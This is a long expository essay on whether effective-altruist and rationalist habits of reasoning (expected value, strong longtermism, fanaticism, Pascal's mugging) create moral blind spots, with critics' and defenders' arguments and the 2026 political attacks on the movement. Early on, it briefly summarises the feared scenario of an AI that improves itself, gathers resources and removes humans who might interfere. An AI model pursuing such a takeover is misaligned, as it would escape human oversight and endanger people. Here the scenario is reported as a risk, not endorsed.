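# Do Rationalist and Effective-Altruist Ways of Reasoning About the Future Create Moral Blind Spots?

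## Expected value, future people and the communities that reason with them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. The rationalist community grew up around blogs, first Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, whose writers wanted to hold truer beliefs and make better decisions. Many people belong to both. Members of both groups tend to assign probabilities to events for which no statistics exist, compare actions by multiplying those probabilities by the stakes, and believe that people who will live in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now. Critics, including some members, say these habits create moral blind spots, meaning harms that a way of reasoning leads people to overlook, undercount or excuse. Defenders answer that ordinary moral thinking has larger blind spots.

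### The two communities

Overcoming Bias opened in 2006. Much of its early readership came for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer whose long series of essays, known as the Sequences, taught probability theory and the psychology of bias. He launched LessWrong in 2009. AI was a topic from the beginning because Yudkowsky had already founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on the dangers of very capable AI.

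Effective altruism began with a concern about poverty. Most of its members trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, according to *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026). Singer argued that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because the child's life matters far more than muddy clothes. Someone who could save a child abroad with a similarly small sacrifice ought to do that too, however far away the child is. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell put this idea into practice by ranking charities on the good they do per dollar. In 2012 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Organisations in the movement have since directed billions of dollars.

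If physical distance is no excuse for failing to help people, distance in time may not be one either. Roughly this reasoning led part of the movement from working on malaria to working on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *The case for reducing existential risks*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a civilisation must survive to have a chance of solving its other problems.

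AI then became the leading candidate for the cause of such a catastrophe. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes two fears. In one, an AI system of roughly human ability designs better versions of itself until it is far more capable than people, gathers resources for whatever aims it has, and removes the humans who might interfere. In the other, an authoritarian government gets such a system first and uses it to make its rule permanent.

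The two groups overlap but are not the same. Of 542 LessWrong users asked in 2023 whether they considered themselves effective altruists, 28% said yes, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. Effective altruists also don't all put the far future first. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that in 2024 active effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism and on the whole seemed to find AI risk less promising than some other causes. An objection to longtermism therefore doesn't apply to many of the effective altruists who fund bednets.

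Outsiders have begun to notice these communities mainly because of AI. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* pointed to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic and whose posts had just set off public alarm about AI. Coxon had spent his formative years in London's rationalist scene. The columnist called the popular versions of these philosophies absurd and was uneasy that so many people who warn about AI hold them, but granted that AI could be dangerous even if the philosophies are absurd.

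### Credences, expected value and future people

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability. Ord, for example, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. That figure is not based on a record of past human extinctions, and many people would say that a probability without solid data behind it is meaningless. Rationalists reply that anyone who acts under uncertainty relies on some such judgement anyway, and that giving a number at least lets other people see the judgement and argue with it.

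They also have a formal argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the two tickets cost $1.20 and pay back $1 whatever the weather. Consistent credences rule out guaranteed losses of this sort, but they can still be wildly wrong, because the argument only requires that they fit together.

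Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In symbols, if an act could lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000. The second has an expected value of 20 lives, so the rule favours it, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

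Someone can use expected value to rank charities and still think that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Consequentialism makes the stronger claim that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of their consequences. About 64% of the LessWrong users who answered a question on it in 2023 accepted it or leaned towards it. Even a consequentialist may keep fixed rules, because they think people who keep them do better in the long run. Naive consequentialism has no fixed rules, and its followers decide each act by their own direct estimate of its consequences. Much of the dispute is about how easily the first kind of consequentialism leads to the second.

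In practice, few people in these communities decide by a single calculation. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by rough proxies (how large, neglected and tractable each one is) and warns readers not to take the estimates literally. Many effective altruists also treat a very strange conclusion as a sign of a mistake in the argument.

The remaining habit concerns whose good is counted. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, so a broken leg in the year 3000 is as bad as one today. It then matters how many people live in each period. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, points out that if far more people are born between the years 2100 and 100,000 than in this century, the stakes in helping the later group are potentially far higher.

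### The step that makes the future dominate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this calculation in the 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which considered what humanity loses while it delays settling space, where vastly more people could live than on Earth. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In a future of a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of the possible wellbeing, while extinction would lose all of it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase to mean the loss from humanity failing to expand, or expanding badly, rather than the loss from delay.

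Bostrom returned to the sum in 2013 with deliberately modest figures, which leave out space settlement and digital minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and each lives a century, the total comes to 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the cut is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million:

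10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

The project is worth 100 million expected lives, even though it will almost certainly change nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a critique of such estimates, with this passage.

If we count only the people now alive, about 8 billion, the sum comes to 8 billion × 10⁻⁸, or 80 lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with antimalarial bednets costs around $4,000. At that rate, saving 80 lives would cost $320,000, and saving the 100 million lives in the earlier sum, which included future people, would cost $400 billion. So if the project costs $1 billion, it is much worse value than bednets when we count only people now alive, and much better value when we include future people.

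Both calculations use the same reduction in risk and the same rule of multiplication. Future lives dominate the result once 10¹⁶ possible lives are counted at full value. Counting them this way requires more than the principle that a broken leg is equally bad in any century. If humanity dies out next year, those 10¹⁶ people will never exist, so they will not suffer or die. Their absence counts as a loss only if a good life that never begins is a loss, more or less as a death is. Many people who would gladly count future people equally would hesitate to accept this. Total utilitarians accept it, and Greaves and MacAskill use the total utilitarian measure of value in their main calculation, though they argue that their conclusion still holds under several changes to that measure.

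Some of the AI scenarios avoid the difficulty. A permanent dictatorship or a civilisation of unhappy digital minds might contain enormous numbers of beings whose lives go badly, and we can call that terrible without a theory about the unborn.

Expected value multiplies an outcome's probability by its payoff. The payoff can grow in proportion to the lives at stake, so a large enough number of lives can make up for any probability above zero. Philosophers call the extreme case fanaticism, which means preferring a chance of an enormous good to a certain, large good, however small the chance.

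### Strong longtermism

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use "longtermism" to mean, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that this is the dominant priority, and Greaves and MacAskill divide that view into two claims.

Their axiological version, which concerns value, says that in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. "The far future" means everything after some distant date, say a hundred years from the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a donor should spend money that isn't restricted to a particular cause, and which career a person should choose. They judge options by the prospects visible at the time,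 not by how things turn out. The claim is comparative, so saving a child from malaria can do a great deal of good and still do little compared with the alternative.

Their deontic version is a claim about duty, that in those same decisions people *ought* to choose an option close to the best for the far future. The step from value to duty needs its own argument, because a person can accept that one outcome would be better while denying any obligation to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill defend the duty only where no serious moral constraint forbids acting on it. A moral constraint is a rule against certain acts, such as killing or fraud, that holds even when breaking it seems to do more good.

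To support the claim about value, they compare what $100 buys. Spending it on bednets saves about 0.025 lives. They compare this with three projects, using three estimates of how many people the future will hold: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸, and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which assumes humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years.

| Expected lives per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
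|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the two larger populations, every project beats the nets, but with the smallest, only AI does. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI case. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below what surveyed experts say, and estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. On these figures, someone who doubts both space settlement and the 1% estimate has little reason to move money away from the nets.

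The argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices. It does not imply that people should settle every question, from traffic law to whether to keep a promise, by considering effects a million years ahead.

### What "blind spot" can mean

People who say this reasoning has blind spots may be making quite different accusations. Suppose a laboratory studies dangerous viruses to prepare for pandemics, and an accident there could kill people in the nearby town.

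Perhaps nobody considers the town. The director's analysis covers the lives that the research could save around the world but leaves out the possible accident, so the harm to the town is unseen. Strong longtermism carries some risk of unseen harm because its claim about value implies that one can identify the best options by looking, in the first instance, only at their far-future effects.

Alternatively, the director might count the risk to the town as five expected deaths and weigh it against 1,000 expected lives saved by the research. If the 1,000 is a bad guess, or if nobody may impose such a danger on people who never agreed to it, the director has counted the harm but wrongly judged that the benefits outweigh it. A defender who thinks the estimate is sound and the trade is permissible will call this a hard choice rather than a blind spot.

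Alternatively, the director may have wanted the laboratory from the start, for the prestige, and done the calculation afterwards. This is an excused harm produced by rationalisation, which means building a justification for what one already wanted to do while believing that the justification came first. The calculation might even be correct. Detecting the problem would require knowing what the director wanted, when they wanted it, and whether a different result would have stopped the project.

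Four camps disagree about which of these failures matters most. Critics of the doctrine hold that a theory that gives the far future nearly all the weight will justify terrible harm to people alive now, even when an honest person applies it correctly. Sceptics of the numbers, such as Thorstad, hold that the estimates are far too high, or have too little support to outweigh harms we can see. Worried insiders hold that the ideas are sound but that people deceive themselves, especially when they believe that everything depends on them, and so need rules they will not break. Defenders of calculation hold that people who refuse to do the sums make the same trade-offs anyway, without examining them, and usually at the expense of strangers who are far away or not yet born.

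## Outside critics: the doctrine itself excuses harm

The philosopher Émile Torres, probably the best-known critic who blames the ideas themselves, used to be a longtermist. In 2019 a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Torres that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls disagreeing strongly but more or less agreeing a few months later. Torres now calls the movement a dangerous cult. Torres's central charge, which doesn't depend on that label, is that a sincere, clear-headed person could apply longtermism correctly and end up approving an atrocity.

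### From astronomical value to permitted harm

In steps, the argument goes like this:

- The right act is the one with the highest expected value.
- The far future could contain an astronomical amount of value, and all of it counts.
- Even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching that future is therefore worth more than almost anything people could lose today.
- Some terrible act would bring about such an increase.
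- So people may commit that act, and perhaps ought to.

Suppose that killing a million people would slightly reduce the risk of extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the reduction must be more than one in 8,000 for the expected lives saved to exceed the million lost. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, which is Bostrom's deliberately modest figure, a reduction of just over one in ten billion is enough. Consequentialists have always had to admit that they would kill in some imaginable case, but longtermism makes the reduction in risk they would need more than a million times smaller.

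The philosopher Alice Crary, who credits Torres with drawing attention to this, is blunter. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argues that the view makes preventing extinction important enough to "justify almost any means", including steps that lead to the deaths of millions. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate violence and that some actively oppose it, but objects that their reasoning contains very few safeguards.

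Longtermists do believe that the future could be enormously valuable, but many reject the other half of the argument, that expected value alone makes an act right. Greaves and MacAskill claim a duty to favour the far future only where no serious moral constraint forbids it. In a 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres accepted part of this reply, agreeing that an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian, but maintained that the movement is biased towards whatever it can quantify. Crary goes further and says that her criticism applies equally to weak longtermism, which makes the future one moral priority among others. That seems wrong for this charge, because "almost any means" follows only if the future outweighs everything else and no rule limits how people may pursue it.

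Someone who does accept both of those things faces a real difficulty. The online essay *A Harmful Idea* compares torturing Joey, to stop him hiding a bomb, with torturing Suzy, to stop her creating a technology. Many moral theories would allow the first in conditions that almost never occur. The essay rules out the second entirely, but a theory that only adds up impersonal good cannot distinguish the two cases if the totals match. The essay calls total utilitarianism by far the most compelling theory for longtermists, and admits that the theory "has a problem here".

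The argument is weakest where it assumes that some terrible act would in fact improve humanity's chances. Killing a million people would also start wars, wreck trust between governments and discredit the killers' cause. An increase in risk of one in ten billion would be enough to condemn the killing if a reduction of that size is enough to justify it, and nobody can estimate the effects of a massacre that finely. Torres was careful to write in Salon (2022) only that longtermism "could 'justify'" actions much worse than fraud. That is true of longtermism held without moral constraints, but it doesn't show that longtermists have drawn the conclusion, or that they would be reasoning well if they did. Still, the verdict would depend on a guess about tiny probabilities, and someone who already wants to commit the act can usually find a guess that supports it.

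### Two quotations in context

Critics also quote longtermists directly. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), a Current Affairs essay, Torres accused longtermists of trivialising the Second World War and the Holocaust, and of giving themselves a "moral excuse" to play down similar atrocities in future. The accusation is based on a passage from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who listed disasters including both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS and called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

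In the same sentence, Bostrom called these events tragic for the people immediately affected. He was arguing that none of them had decided the long-term fate of the species, which is true but doesn't justify causing another such event. Still, a person who gets used to ranking events on that scale will place the Holocaust near the bottom, and I think this is the fairer version of Torres's complaint. Closer to what Torres fears, Bostrom also wrote in that paper that a powerful country or coalition might have to act alone and pre-emptively against an existential threat, even if that infringed another country's sovereignty. Governments claim much the same right against ordinary threats, so this position doesn't depend on longtermism, but Bostrom is a longtermist and was seriously contemplating force.

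The other quotation comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, an early defence of the overwhelming importance of the far future. Beckstead argued that people in rich countries are more innovative and economically productive, so saving a life there matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Crary cites this as evidence of racism in longtermist thinking. She also reports that he later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first.

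The qualifier "other things being equal" matters a lot, because saving a life costs far less in a poor country. A longtermist can therefore accept Beckstead's argument and keep buying bednets. But the case for bednets then depends on their staying cheap. Most people who believe in human equality think it rules out that kind of ranking of lives altogether. The critics are right that the theory implies such a ranking, though Beckstead recommended nothing harmful because of it.

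### Singer and the revolutionary utopias

According to the Taipei Times (2023), Torres has said that longtermism rests on the kind of principles people once used to justify mass murder and genocide. Peter Singer had already made a milder version of the comparison, which carried some weight because his thought experiment about a drowning child had inspired effective altruism.

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responded to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had suggested that people alive this century may decide whether the galaxy ever fills with life. Singer accepted that this could be true, but cited Torres's point that a focus on existential risk can make every other problem seem almost insignificant while justifying almost anything that improves our odds of survival. He wrote that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism as the goal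 of history to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis had used the vision of a thousand-year Reich to justify extermination and slavery. Singer didn't suggest that any living longtermist would countenance atrocities, but he added that Marx had never imagined that a regime would terrorise people in his name.

Singer proposed favoring ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future. He argued that reducing poverty and educating people are as likely as almost anything else to move things in the right direction if this century is decisive, and will have been worth doing even if it isn't.

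One reader of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a view can be dangerous without being false, so the sensible response may be to present it carefully. The same reader asked why Singer grouped longtermism with utopian ideologies when it could as easily belong with the movements that widened the circle of moral concern. Another argued that Singer's comparison would also count against concern for farm animals. Someone could have warned the young Singer that people who learned how many billions of animals suffer on farms might use the fact to justify genocide, the reader argued, and he would have been right to ignore the warning. This reader also reported never having seen a prominent researcher on existential risk publicly recommend violence.

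The animal example is a good one, but it leaves out the belief that worried Singer, which is that one short period will settle the value of everything that comes after. The revolutionaries believed something like that, as do people who think they live at the hinge of history, but campaigners against factory farming generally don't. If everything depends on the next few decades, nobody can make up for a failure later, so patience and compromise look much riskier. Singer's examples don't show how often this belief leads to cruelty, since he chose two of the worst regimes in history and left out the many people who expected a final, decisive age and harmed nobody.

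His remedy also has a drawback. One reader thought fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as direct work such as AI safety research, and Singer gave no evidence that it does. If the reader is right, Singer is asking longtermists to accept some extra risk of extinction to guard against their own doctrine. That tradeoff might be worthwhile, but he didn't argue for it in those terms.

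### What an impersonal standpoint leaves out

Crary's main argument is separate from the one she shares with Torres. She thinks effective altruists cannot work out what does the most good, because they try to do it from no particular standpoint. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called this position "the point of view of the universe". From there, everyone's wellbeing counts equally, regardless of who they are or how they came to need help.

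Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) starts from the objection, already developed by economists and political theorists, that effective altruists prefer single interventions with effects they can measure soon, and so tend to neglect organised efforts to change the institutions that cause suffering. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which ranks animal charities. In 2019 it gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, at least eight of which dealt with farmed animals. Six of those eight worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming, and two on changing the system. The evaluator explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms. Crary worries that donors who follow these ratings may end up strengthening the industry that causes the animals' suffering.

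Effective altruists usually accept the criticism and propose to measure better. They say that political movements have consequences too, which historians and sociologists can help to assess. Crary replies that better measurement won't be enough. Following a group of Oxford philosophers from around the Second World War, including Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot, she holds that people can recognise some values only if they have developed the right sensitivity to them. Indigenous and anti-racist movements, for example, protest against long-standing wrongs for which nobody has made reparation. An observer who compares only present levels of wellbeing will see that a group is poor but miss that someone owes it reparation.

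The complaint about measurement fits the charity rankers much better than longtermists, who fund AI safety while admitting they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. The complaint about standpoint applies to both groups, and in her later article Crary applies it to climate change. Ord wrote that thirteen degrees of warming would be a calamity on an unprecedented scale but not an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's best guess was that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Both were asking whether warming could end humanity. Crary thinks the question itself distorts the issue, because it makes the people whom climate change is already killing and displacing seem relatively unimportant. She adds that both writers look for solutions inside the existing economy, such as clean energy and agreements between governments.

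Crary doesn't quite prove that the method is to blame. MacAskill also wrote that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits, but the remark could equally show that someone who starts from the point of view of the universe can notice a political cause. She has good evidence of a tendency, but she claims that the standpoint disqualifies anyone who adopts it from seeing systematic injustice. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes a position that is easier to defend. It agrees with longtermists that long-term risks from AI deserve attention and with effective altruists that evidence matters, but finds both schools weak on the social and political effects of AI.

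Crary builds on an earlier objection by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who receives an offer to work on chemical and biological weapons. George thinks such weapons are wrong, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian finds it fairly obvious that George should take the job and do it slowly. Williams objected that this calculation treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to weigh, which he must drop as soon as other people's plans change the result. A person who lived like this would be a channel for producing good results, alienated from the commitments that made his actions his own. Williams called this an attack on integrity, though he didn't insist that George must refuse the job.

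Crary reports that effective altruists tend to find the objection self-indulgent, because it seems to put George's moral purity above the people his weapons might kill. She thinks they miss a better version of it, in which the detached standpoint deprives people of what they need to recognise what matters. Williams noticed how readily a utilitarian will treat a strong reluctance to do something as mere squeamishness. Sometimes it is, but reluctance is also one of the ordinary ways people find out that they are about to do something terrible, and someone who has learned to discount it has lost a warning. This seems to me the most useful thing Williams's objection adds to the argument about blind spots, and it applies however carefully someone calculates.

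### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

To explain where these ideas come from, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. Mathur (2026) spells it out in *P(doom)*. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and extropians are an especially optimistic branch of them. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists want to spread minds through space. The remaining letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these are overlapping subcultures that share assumptions and together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence.

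In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the bundle to eugenics, the twentieth-century attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Part of their evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. They think the old ambition survives in the hope of creating something better that replaces or surpasses ordinary humans, while marginalised people are harmed. Crary makes a similar connection, quoting Bostrom's statement that a "transformative change of human biological nature" may be needed to avoid existential catastrophe and noting that Ord has some sympathy with this. She also mentions Bostrom's anti-Black email from the mid-1990s and his January 2023 apology for it, which she considers racist too, though she says her objections don't ultimately rest on such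 things.

The main reply is that this is an argument from association. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the term can help outsiders who might otherwise read Yudkowsky without knowing anything about transhumanism. But it argues that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the seven ideas as a believer in all the rest, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Critics also connect the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with these ideologies, yet he has publicly listed "existential risk" among the slogans of technology's enemies. A label that covers both him and the people he is attacking doesn't predict much about what someone will do. According to Lawfare, even the writer Adam Becker, a critic of these groups, calls their shared ideology "sprawling and ill defined".

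Some critics rely on more than association. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* points out that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, want humanity to build it eventually, once people know how to control it. This is a fair point about their hopes, and readers of their warnings may well miss it, but it isn't eugenics. Huxley's career doesn't settle what someone who fears AI in 2026 thinks about eugenics, either. To support the charge, critics would need to find longtermists who rank people by inherited traits or want the state to manage reproduction, and wanting people to be able to enhance themselves is neither.

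### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Crary concedes that many longtermists don't contemplate extreme measures, then cites Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as an apparent exception. The paper is also the best evidence for the charge from technologists and the political right that the fear of extinction excuses surveillance and coercion.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physics had made it possible to set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a source of electricity. Governments couldn't have banned the materials, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to cause an explosion. He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing,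 some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing crimes before they happen and at cooperating globally.

He then describes what preventing them might involve. Everyone on Earth would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Computers would watch the recordings, and suspicious behaviour would bring in a human monitor and, if necessary, the police. Torres reads this as a call to seriously consider real-time surveillance of everyone on the planet.

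That description of the paper is accurate, provided the stress falls on "consider". Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name. He warned that building the machinery for totalitarian rule is risky even if the builders never intend to use it. He argued only that a vulnerable world would give us one reason in favour of such a system, which other reasons might outweigh. Longtermists also have a strong reason against it, because a permanent global dictatorship would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

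The paper is also a poor example of what longtermism in particular can justify. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a halving of world economic output that lasts more than a decade. Anyone who believed that such a disaster was nearly certain might accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent it, without considering the distant future. The argument depends on an estimate of danger that nobody can check. Governments have often used such estimates to expand their powers and have seldom given the powers back, so the critics are right to be suspicious. But they are objecting to emergency reasoning in general, which many security services use as well as longtermists.

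### The political attacks of 2026

Sankar (2026) made the complaint about coercion political in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*. Shyam Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. On 14 September he compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, the small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. He argued that effective altruists want to restrict ordinary Americans' access to AI and agree only that the public should not control the future. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Attempted Coup'* that the article came after several AI researchers had resigned over safety.

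Sankar and Singer both mention Lenin, but they worry about different people. Singer feared what followers might do to others in the name of a glorious future. Sankar objects to unelected experts who decide which risks everybody else may take. His objection is a serious one for any safety rule, but it applies equally to the companies that build the systems, since they don't consult the public either. It is also a weak argument against rules that a legislature passes after an open debate.

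The same week, officials in the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). A second post said the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Trump's own remarks were about AI fears in general, which he called a hoax. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already been talking about a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, according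 to Fortune (2025).

The fullest version of the case was a memo that circulated inside the White House later in September. According to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there wrote it. The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he isn't a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. Torres, who otherwise has little in common with the adviser, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

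Most of the memo's list is a complaint about impartiality, which effective altruists openly defend. They think a foreign child's life matters as much as an American child's, and people who disagree have found a difference of values, not an overlooked harm. Only the last item, about hypothetical people and the living, overlaps with what Torres and Singer say, and it fits strong longtermists better than it fits the active effective altruists who said in a 2024 survey that they were lukewarm about longtermism.

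The administration mainly worried that safety rules would leave the United States behind China. Forlini reads the campaign as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it could lead to legislation. If so, it hadn't obviously worked, since 63% of Americans in a recent Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The officials may still be right about the philosophy, but they offered very little argument about it.

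Critics on the left resumed their own attack within weeks. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and the oligarchy they already wanted. Crary had similarly argued that longtermists tell donors their success has singled them out to save the world, but say nothing about how they got the money. Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's 2022 book as a close match for his own philosophy. The critics' charge is rationalisation, and a billionaire's enthusiasm for a convenient idea is weak evidence for it, because people endorse ideas that suit them whether or not those ideas changed what they did. Better evidence would be a donor who dropped the philosophy as soon as following it became expensive.

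## Sceptics of the numbers: why large estimates can mislead

Someone can agree with longtermists that future people matter as much as we do and that we should multiply probabilities by stakes, but still think longtermism does harm because it uses the wrong numbers. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a donor who moves $1 million from bednets to AI safety gives up roughly 250 lives. If the estimate behind that decision was a million times too high, the donor counted those lives but, because of the error, gave them up for almost no benefit.

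### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In 2007 Yudkowsky, himself a rationalist, described an embarrassing example called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom later turned into a short dialogue. In a simple version, an unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. You think there is one chance in a billion that he will. If he promises $1 billion, the expected reward is $1, so you keep your money. If he promises $1 trillion, the expected reward is $1,000, so you should pay if you go by expected value. If you then decide he is less trustworthy than you thought, he can offset the lower odds by promising more.

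The online essay *introduction to expected value fanaticism* uses years of life instead of money, which avoids the objection that nobody can enjoy a trillion dollars. In its example, a magic potion will almost certainly kill you on the spot, but there is a one in a billion chance that it gives you, your family and your friends each a happy life lasting a trillion years. Few people would drink it, even though the expected value for you alone is 1,000 years of life, far more than you could otherwise have left.

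A common reply to the mugger is that his promise becomes less believable as it grows. If you think he is a million times less likely to deliver a reward a million times larger, he gains nothing by raising his offer. This reply works against a stranger who can promise anything, but less well against arguments about extinction, because the size of the possible future is estimated from facts about the Earth and the galaxy rather than made up by someone who wants your money.

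Longtermists also point out that the risks they worry about aren't tiny. Ord's estimate is one in six. But a single donation reduces the risk only slightly. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, $1 billion of spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so $100 lowers it by one in a trillion, which does look like Pascal's mugging. Defenders compare donating to voting in a national election, where one ballot almost never matters but millions of them decide the result. The comparison is fair if the $1 billion really would reduce the risk, but there is no hard evidence that it would.

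### What it costs to reject fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts what expected value implies in these cases, although most people who see the implication conclude that something must be wrong with expected value. Wilkinson imagines someone with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bednets or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, infinitely many happy lives may follow. His own intuition is that the bednets are better, but he thinks we should overrule it because people judge small probabilities badly and because every way of avoiding fanaticism turns out worse.

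Nearly everyone would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion. But if you keep making such trades, each time giving up a millionth of your remaining chance for vastly more lives, then after about 21 million trades the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion, although each trade looked like an improvement. To stop along the way, you have to hold that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for losing a millionth of your chance. Wilkinson admits that some people will be willing to accept this.

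Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has a further, more serious problem. Someone who would rather save one life for certain than take a 90% chance of saving two should presumably also prefer saving a thousand for certain to a 90% chance of saving two thousand, since only the scale has changed. Wilkinson shows that those who reject fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept a strange threshold in probability, where an astronomical prize is no better than a trivial one that is very slightly more likely.

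Wilkinson's last argument concerns ancient Egypt. If we judge outcomes by all the value in history, our uncertainty about the total includes uncertainty about how well life went for the Egyptians, which we can't affect. He proves that when this uncertainty is spread widely enough, adding it to both options can make the risky one at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even a very cautious person should then choose the risky option, though they would have seen no advantage in it if they had known all about Egypt.

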